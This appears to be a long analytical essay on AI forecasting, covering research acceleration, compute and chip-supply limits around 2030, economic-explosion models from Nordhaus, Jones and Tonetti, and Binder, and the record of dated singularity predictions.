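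Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A company can train its models on the kinds of tasks that tests contain, which raises scores faster than general ability. Epoch AI found a possible example in the earlier acceleration, in 2024. The one measure that didn't speed up was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on working under such tight limits. METR's comparison with other developers gives some reason to think that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals, but less tuning is only one of METR's two explanations for the gap. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests in Anthropic's index, which makes the recent pace harder to measure.

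Reasoning training, nostalgebraist's proposed explanation, remains a strong alternative, though OpenAI's pretraining record counts somewhat against it. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it doesn't directly explain why OpenAI's models suddenly got better at predicting text in 2026. OpenAI seems to have had another acceleration, of a different kind, that hadn't shown up in the public index. This doesn't show that AI caused it, or that Anthropic's acceleration has the same cause.

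The public evidence rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, makes hiring unlikely to be the main cause, and leaves reasoning training and benchmark tuning as partial explanations. I think AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.2 to 2 by the autumn of 2026, but that the case for 1.7 specifically depends on evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen.

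More chips for experiments may be the most important of the remaining explanations, because their effect is hard to separate from AI's contribution. Tadepalli counts the extra chips that faster researchers receive as a separate cause, but someone could credit AI with the whole effect on the grounds that the chips would have been much less useful without it. Either way, a speed-up that depends on giving researchers more chips every year can continue only while the company can buy them.

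## Whether fast progress depends on growth that ends around 2030

AI has improved quickly partly because companies keep increasing the computing power, money and staff they put into it, far faster than the economy grows. They can't do that for long. Forecasters who estimate when these increases must slow tend to arrive at a date near 2030, which is why the year comes up so often.

Benjamin Todd set out the argument in March 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, and updated it in October 2026. He thinks that either AI will be good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow markedly. To sustain progress, AI has to bring in enough revenue to pay for its next round of training before that becomes unaffordable, and it has to take over research before companies run out of people to hire. Todd expects to know the result between 2028 and 2032.

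His figures show how large the slowdown could be. Companies have increased the compute used to train the best models about fourfold a year, and better algorithms make it go three times as far, so "effective compute" has grown 12-fold a year. From 2029, Todd suggests, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year and chip efficiency by 30%, so compute would grow by roughly 50%. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year, and progress that used to take two years would take

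2 × ln 12 / ln 4.5 ≈ 3.3 years.

If algorithms also improved by only 50% a year, it would take about six years. Their improvement probably would slow, because researchers need chips for experiments and each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and it can't repeat that growth many times.

### How fast the inputs are growing

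The first three rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as of 5 November. The power figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the revenue figure is from You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

| Input | Recent growth | After four more years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5 times a year | 625 times as much |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times a year | 150 times |
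| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times a year | 39 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | 28 times |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | At least 3 times a year | At least 81 times |

These trends can't all continue. If they did, training runs would use 625 times as much compute, but the chips sold each year would provide only 39 times as much, so one run would need a share of the new chips 16 times as large as today's.

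Companies have kept training compute growing faster than chip supply partly by doing two things they can't keep doing indefinitely. First, they have made training runs longer. Epoch AI found that this provided about a third of the growth, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because those over about nine months don't make economic sense. Second, they have taken a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

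The price of a training run is a less serious limit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive runs so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. A run 150 times as expensive would cost tens of billions, which the biggest technology companies could afford.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, but that figure needs care because a run rate scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports the revenue the company booked in that quarter, which comes to about $46 billion a year.

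### Which limit comes first

Suppose the total computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. A dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so spending has to grow about 1.68-fold a year (2.5/1.49). Investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts.

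Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the chips' finest circuits. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a figure of about 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips, which I take to mean per gigawatt produced each year. ASML makes about 70 machines a year, rising to 100 by 2030, when the world should have about 700 in total. Counting back from 700 gives the number available in earlier years.

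| Year | Investment needed | New capacity | Share of all EUV machines needed | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue if it triples yearly | If it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 26 GW | 27% | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 44 GW | 37% | $0.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.8 trillion | 74 GW | 51% | $0.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.7 trillion | 125 GW | 73% | $2.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
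| 2030 | $8.0 trillion | 210 GW | 105% | $8.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

If growth stayed on trend, by 2030 it would need more EUV machines than exist. It should hit the limit sooner, because phones and ordinary computers need the machines too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes, in a cautious estimate, that AI could use only half of them. In that case, growth would hit the limit in 2028.

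Money could run short even earlier. In 2028 the investment would be three times the two companies' revenue even if that revenue had tripled every year. Other companies also earn money from AI, and Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses. But in June Epoch AI projected that investment by five of the biggest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders and shareholders have to supply more and more of the money. The first limit is probably chip production, unless lenders and shareholders lose confidence and money runs short first.

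Electricity looks less likely to be the first limit, though supply would be tight. The world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026 and would have about 174 GW by the end of 2028 if the trend continued. If the US had 70% of that, it would need about 120 GW. Todd cites a projection that the US will add almost 160 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2028, so AI would take most of that. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could pay two or three times the usual price. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), the analyst expected ASML to be the main constraint by 2030 and didn't expect power in the US to be a problem.

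Europe 2031, a scenario project, expects growth to slow to 25% a year by 2031 and forecasts about 370 GW that year. If the trend in the table continued, the world would pass 500 GW by the end of 2030.

### What a falling yearly chance does to a forecast

If growth slows around 2030, the decisive AI should be less likely to arrive in any later year. In a made-up example, one forecaster gives a 15% chance for every year from 2027, provided it hasn't happened already. Another gives the same chance through 2030, then 4% a year.

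| | 15% every year | 15% through 2030, then 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 48% | 48% |
| Median | 2031 | 2032 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 80% | 2036 | 2054 |
| New median if nothing has happened by the end of 2030 | 2035 | 2047 |

The medians in 2026 are only a year apart, because both forecasters are already near 50% when they start to disagree. Comparing only the medians would miss an 18-year difference in when the chance reaches 80%. If the starting chance is 10% a year instead of 15%, the medians also move further apart, to 2033 and 2037.

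A real forecast has almost the same shape. In August 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he didn't reach 90% probability until October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues. Those dates imply a yearly chance of arrival, if it hasn't already happened, of about 18% up to the median and about 4% afterwards. Halstead's median was January 2029, and Halstead reached 90% in 2050. Both forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slowed development.

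Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including decades of fairly normal life. He says these estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

### Whether the limits will hold

Predictions that AI is about to run into a limit have a mixed record. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. The paper therefore expected a trillion-dollar cluster to slip from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's spending on compute was then growing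 about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

So the slowdown hadn't reached the leading companies, but it may have started elsewhere. The computing power of newly sold chips grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. The leading companies could still speed up by taking a larger share of new chips.

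The main obstacle has also kept changing. According to Dylan Patel, it moved from chip packaging in 2023 to power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and then to chip production and memory. Companies overcame the earlier obstacles by spending money and, in one case, by building very fast. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more usual. EUV machines may be a harder obstacle to overcome. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even if AI did all of ASML's engineering work, the company would still depend on specialized suppliers for parts, and those suppliers have manufacturing limits of their own.

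Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, which implies that better use of chips raised capacity about 1.8-fold. This weakens the claim that progress needs ever more hardware but doesn't refute it, because companies made those gains while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly.

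Todd accepts that revenue could pay for more growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, and could invest far more if its customers were earning trillions. Rising prices already give it a reason to invest more. Compute used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting it rose about 30% in four months in 2026. Dylan Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that costs about $1.40 an hour to provide.

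Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a project announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. But Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the debt with that promise pays 5.75% interest, while investors wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it, partly because they would also be repaid last. The $50 billion is also small next to the trillions in the table. The Information reports an estimate that the data centres the world may want by 2030 would cost nearly $7 trillion, and describes capital as the main bottleneck.

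Revenue also can't triple forever. According to a calculation by You and Bye, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. Competition may slow it sooner. According to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI cut prices on two models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese models, and its loss grew faster than its revenue.

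### Signs of strain

According to Dylan Patel, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing power to OpenAI, fell sharply in the second half of 2025 because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for all it had ordered. Suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months, until it had raised a lot more money. Falling share prices don't stop a data centre that is already funded, but they make the next one more expensive to finance. If prices stay low for a year or two, the slowdown could come before 2030. But the 2025 scare passed within months, and by mid-2026 demand for AI output seemed to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in demand at about tenfold a year and growth in supply at three- to fourfold.

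Companies have already run into limits on memory. It now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, and according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, it accounts for 30% of the big technology companies' investment. Advanced chip factories are filling up too. Todd estimates that AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity, most of which went to mobile phones until recently. AI companies can keep outbidding phone makers for a while, but taking the other half would only double their supply, which is less than a year's growth at recent rates.

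Local opposition is harder to quantify, but it can delay construction through the permit process. US environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expected them to matter less in the political climate of 2025. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere after some delay. A state or national law could restrict construction much more. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, a law passed in 2027 would have its main effect from 2029.

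### What a slowdown would change

Even if growth slowed, the world would still have a huge stock of chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data centres will draw 12 times as much power in 2031 as at the start of 2026, and that their chips will do more computation per watt. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies can keep training new models even with a fixed amount of compute.

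A slowdown would probably delay an intelligence explosion but wouldn't rule one out. If better software is enough to cause one, someone could find the missing idea in 2036 and use it on existing chips. That explosion might be faster than one in 2028, because there would be enough chips to run many more AI researchers from the start. People would have longer to prepare, though perhaps less time to react once it began.

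Slower progress would delay systems capable of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, giving governments longer to prepare. Todd also expects openly available models to catch up if the best ones stop improving quickly. That would make it harder for one company to turn a lead into lasting power, though it would put capable AI in more hands. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue anyway, as businesses and governments kept replacing people with existing AI.

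The cause of the slowdown would determine how much calmer those years would be. If investors gave up because AI earned too little, companies would have less money to race with. If AI was earning trillions but the world couldn't make enough chips, chips would be worth more, and companies and governments would have a stronger reason to fight over them.

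## Whether faster AI progress would produce an economic singularity

AI companies can keep multiplying their spending only if the rest of the economy pays them far more than it does now. People who expect an economic singularity think this will happen, and that AI will then speed up growth in the rest of the economy. Income per person doubles every 35 years at 2% annual growth, about the US average since 1870, and would double in about 2.6 years at 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as about ten times the typical rate in today's most advanced economies.

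### How growth could explode

Today, a company that doubles its number of machines usually can't double its output, because it also needs more people to run them, and nobody can manufacture workers. If machines could do every job, that limit would disappear, because factories would produce the workers as well as the tools. The extra output would then pay for more of both.

The speed would depend on how much output people reinvested. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the US capital stock (machines, buildings and so on) equals 2.5 years of output, that 5% of it wears out each year, and that 20% of output goes into new capital. If machines did all the work and nothing else changed, growth would be

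0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year,

which is about what these figures give for today's economy. Reinvesting everything would raise it to 1/2.5 − 0.05, or 35%. So explosive growth takes more than full automation. People also have to consume a much smaller share of output, or the machines have to become more productive.

If the machines didn't improve, growth could be very fast but would settle at a steady rate. It would keep accelerating only if the machines kept improving, which could happen if AI did the research too. Jones and Tonetti cite Tom Davidson's 2021 work and Epoch AI's 2025 work, including its GATE model, among the studies that describe this route to explosive growth.

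Erdil and Besiroglu examined a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth from AI. They complain that many of the sceptics' arguments lack numbers. A sceptic who says that land or energy would run short, for example, needs to show that this would happen before growth became explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that figure, partly because estimating it means applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

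### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus studied how an approaching singularity would appear in economic data. In his model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily computers can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, computers take over a growing share of production and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering because other inputs limit production. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the workforce constant and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

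In a 2017 revision of the paper, he applied six tests to US data that mostly ended around 2014. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Expected sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Time left on that trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to decide | No estimate |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | No estimate |
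| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output | No estimate |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | It rose, especially for intellectual property such as software | More than 100 years |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity gains | No broad sign of hidden gains in other industries | No estimate |

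He also looked at 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, overall growth would speed up. Instead, that share fell slightly, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1% a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests are good evidence that none was under way in 2014, but the dates in the last column deserve little weight. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income, and he estimated when that would happen by extending the recent trend in a straight line, even though the process is supposed to accelerate. Nordhaus also explains why the last steps of automation could matter more than the earlier ones. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

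The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of the six tests every month (productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital) and adds others, such as energy use. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the lab thinks a singularity might raise or lower it. On 1 July 2026, two of its twelve series showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence, and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

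The lab compares each series with its level in 2010, so a series that kept rising as it had before 2010 counts as evidence. That may be why six of the twelve series count, when the lab's thresholds would produce only two or three such results by chance. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that began long before modern AI. According to Haver Analytics, labour's share of US business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and no AI-driven fall had followed by early 2026. The growth rates of output and productivity, which would be the most direct evidence, showed no break from the past.

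### Why slow tasks hold back the rest

Charles Jones is the best-known economist to argue that an economic explosion would be slow, although forecasters of an intelligence explosion borrowed his model of research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet spread. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate even though computers do the calculations almost instantly.

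Jones calls the tasks that stay slow "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. According to Jones and Tonetti's account of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may hold it back.

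Suppose that making a product takes ten tasks, all equally productive at the start, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, which makes them poor substitutes for one another. If five of the tasks become free, output doubles, just as instant coding could only double the speed of the research project that was half coding. If nine become free, output rises tenfold, and improving those nine further adds nothing.

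Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free, and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the US economy | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour, about a third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
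| Nine-tenths of all tasks | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti favour a σ of 0.3, at which free cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth. The table shows how sensitive this result is to σ. If σ were 1, making even one task free would make output infinite.

The formula also leaves out what happens to workers whose jobs are automated. If office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, free cognitive labour would raise output by about 48% instead of 19%. In the ten-task example, if people do all the work at first and can switch tasks, automating half of it raises output fourfold, and automating nine-tenths raises it a hundredfold. Many accountants would not be good electricians, so the actual gain is probably between what it would be with no switching and with perfect switching.

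Jones and Tonetti's full simulation does let workers move. It has two versions, both based on how fast machines have improved relative to people since 1950. In the first, AI continues the trend across US business as a whole, with machines' productivity at each task growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. US growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

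The faster version doesn't match the present economy, because its growth starts at 4.2%. The slower version depends on a shaky estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti got this estimate by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". It put the automated share of tasks in US business at about 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

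A bigger limitation is that the model automates research at the same pace as everything else. It therefore can't show the effects of an intelligence explosion in which AI took over research years before construction or nursing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, gives 13% growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

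Jones's elasticity of 0.3 measures substitution between tasks, while Nordhaus's figure of about 1 measures substitution between machines and workers, so the two don't conflict. A restaurant can't make up for a shortage of cooks by hiring waiters, but a robot might replace the cook, the waiter or both. Poor substitution between tasks therefore holds growth back only while some of the tasks need people. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that growth can become explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes. In its model, data make machines better at each task, and more machines produce more data. Together they make growth explode, though either alone would give only finite growth.

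Jones agrees that growth could explode once machines had taken over every weak link. He and his opponents mainly disagree about how long it would take to automate the last ones.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Many of the remaining weak links are physical. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that they would not last long. He thinks an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s, he points out, so skilled physical work does not require a person on the spot. Robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

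Binder used US government tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The tables show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed to make aluminium. He calculated how quickly a set of industries could reproduce itself if robots did all the work and nearly all the output went into further growth. He found that physical output would double about once a year with production methods from 2017 and no new technology.

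This is faster than the 35% in the simple calculation above because Binder's economy would produce mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half the output went to consumption, the doubling time would be 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Binder doesn't expect minerals to run short soon, and mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth.

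The economy would need several years to reach that pace, because it now has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that once AI can do all cognitive work, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

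That last forecast looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output has been doubling about every three years on average, and that a shortage of high-precision reducers (a type of gearbox) limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That limit is 30 times current production, which implies that about 17,000 are made a year now. Reaching 17 million a year in four years would take ten doublings, or one every five months. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, but says output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Binder can reply that investors would convert existing factories, since robots use many of the same kinds of parts as cars.

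Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to Jones for steel and robots, but a weaker one for gross domestic product (GDP). If people want human teachers and carers, those services will take up a growing share of their spending as goods get cheaper. GDP could then grow slowly while factories doubled their output every year. Binder does not convert his figures into GDP, because prices would change too much for the result to mean anything.

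Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that reproduce themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. The first phase matters for timing because it could raise output before anyone had built many robots. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for output doubling every week, which would multiply it by about a million in 20 weeks. Nothing in Binder's tables supports that speed, so it depends on technology that doesn't exist.

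They also think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One good reason is that building a second robot factory requires no new discoveries, so it doesn't matter if ideas are getting harder to find.

Stanford's tracker includes a measure of how close industry is to reproducing itself. The measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up paying for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make machines without any human work. The share has been flat or falling slightly in electronics, the industry where a rise might seem most likely.

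### What the productivity figures show

The best recent news for optimists was a February 2026 estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). The US added only 181,000 jobs that year, far fewer than the government first reported, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that businesses were starting to benefit from their investment in AI.

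At 2.7% a year, output per hour doubles in 26 years instead of 50. That would greatly improve living standards, but it is far from explosive growth. One good year is also weak evidence of a lasting change. In July, the tracker run by Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab still showed no break in labour productivity.

Faster growth may also not last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which made people more productive as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. Other inventions have longer-lasting effects on productivity growth, and Baily and colleagues consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. Productivity figures from the first years of adoption aren't enough to answer it, because both kinds of invention raise growth at the start.

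GDP figures can also make AI look more useful than it is, because they count a data centre when a company builds it, even if the AI inside never helps anyone. AI spending is now so large that U.S. corporate investment in equipment would have been shrinking without it, according to an analyst's estimate reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) tries to infer what investors expect, and calculates that the spending planned through 2027 makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a reasonable bet on a very profitable industry even if the rest of the economy never grew explosively.

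Economists' estimates of how much AI will raise productivity growth over the next decade are much lower than anything the explosion models predict. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Even the higher figure is about a fortieth of the increase needed to raise growth from 2% to 30%. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's essentially assume AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. The criticism is fair, since AI is already well past that level, but it doesn't show how much too low the estimates are.

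Better forecasts of AI progress might not settle the dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### How far apart the two explosions could be

An intelligence explosion could easily come before an economic one, because it requires AI to automate only research, inside companies that already own the chips. An economic explosion also requires robots and factories that nobody has built yet.

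Binder's figures suggest a gap of about four years in a fast case. If electricity generation doubles in four years and then again in two, it grows by an average of 19% a year over the first period and 41% a year over the second. So if AI that could do all cognitive work arrived in 2028, this part of the economy would reach 30% growth in about 2032. Superintelligence might shorten the gap by designing better robots and factories, but it would have to start with existing factories and power stations. Regulation or a shortage of parts could add years, and if Jones is right about weak links, the gap would be decades.

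There might also be no economic explosion if people kept some essential jobs for themselves, or if governments prevented companies from building the robots. Binder thinks governments would find it hard to prevent this, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

An economic explosion could also happen without an intelligence explosion. Binder's calculation assumes AI that can do what people do at a competitive price, but no recursive self-improvement or other new technology. Such AI could arrive through decades of ordinary progress, so someone who thinks the research loop is too weak to sustain itself could still expect explosive growth in the 2040s.

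For the next few years, the more important possibility is that AI becomes extremely capable while the economy looks normal. US growth of 2% or 3% in 2030 would be strong evidence against an economic singularity by then, but it would be little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, and it would not show that AI was safe. Jones points out that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may make the harm come sooner, because someone who wants to wreck a system needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and useless at most other jobs might add very little to GDP and still help an attacker hack the financial system.

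## How well dated forecasts have done, and what surveys and markets say

Some well-known dates for a singularity have passed without one, including Friday, 13 November 2026, last month. Others will arrive soon.

### Curves that should have reached infinity by now

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted them with the formula

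*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula more or less divides 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. It matched two thousand years of data with a typical error of about 7%. The date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so nobody was meant to take the exact day seriously. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to Time magazine, von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite.

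The formula had a theory behind it. Animals that can't communicate mostly compete with one another, so crowding slows their population growth. People can cooperate, so von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that a larger population would be better at feeding itself and would grow faster.

On this curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time. The curve gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, 5.5 billion in 1993, 11 billion in 2010 and roughly 50 billion in 2023. The 1993 figure was about right, but the real population was only 7 billion in 2010 and 8 billion in 2023.

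The fit failed because people started having fewer children. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1993 and 6% in 2010. Actual growth peaked at around 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Because growth had at first exceeded the required rate, the population stayed ahead of the curve long after growth became too slow. In 1987, about a decade after that happened, the management scholar Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone checking whether AI is on a runaway curve could be misled in the same way if they look at how capable it is instead of whether its doubling time is still getting shorter.

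Yakovenko refitted von Foerster's population curve with data up to 2023. He found that it describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and that it would have reached infinity in 2030. His new curve instead peaks that year at 8.2 billion people, while the United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s. The new curve fits past data well, but von Foerster's did too, so a good fit doesn't show that the forecast is right.

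David Roodman's 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. Its central date for infinite output was 2047. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev reanalysed two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilization. The gaps between turning points keep shrinking, and the fitted curves reach a singularity in about 2027 for one list and 2029 for the other. Korotayev expects the long acceleration to give way to a slowdown around then, as it did with population, rather than to an explosion.

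The lists are weaker evidence than the population counts, because somebody had to choose the turning points. A person writing in 2000 will naturally count the telephone, the computer and the internet as separate events, but the invention of farming as one. Such a list will show history speeding up towards the author's own time even if it didn't.

### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

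Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did the most to make the singularity famous, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected machine intelligence in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

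Kurzweil compared the number of operations a brain performs each second with the trend in computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks methods of this kind have a surprisingly good record, noting that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, were both predicting human-level AI in the late 2020s by about 2000. Their dates look much better now than they did for most of the time since. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same idea in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's more elaborate 2020 version, which estimated the computing power needed to train a brain rather than run one, had a median of 2050. Because these methods have given dates 40 years apart, they deserve only modest credit if one of the dates turns out to be about right.

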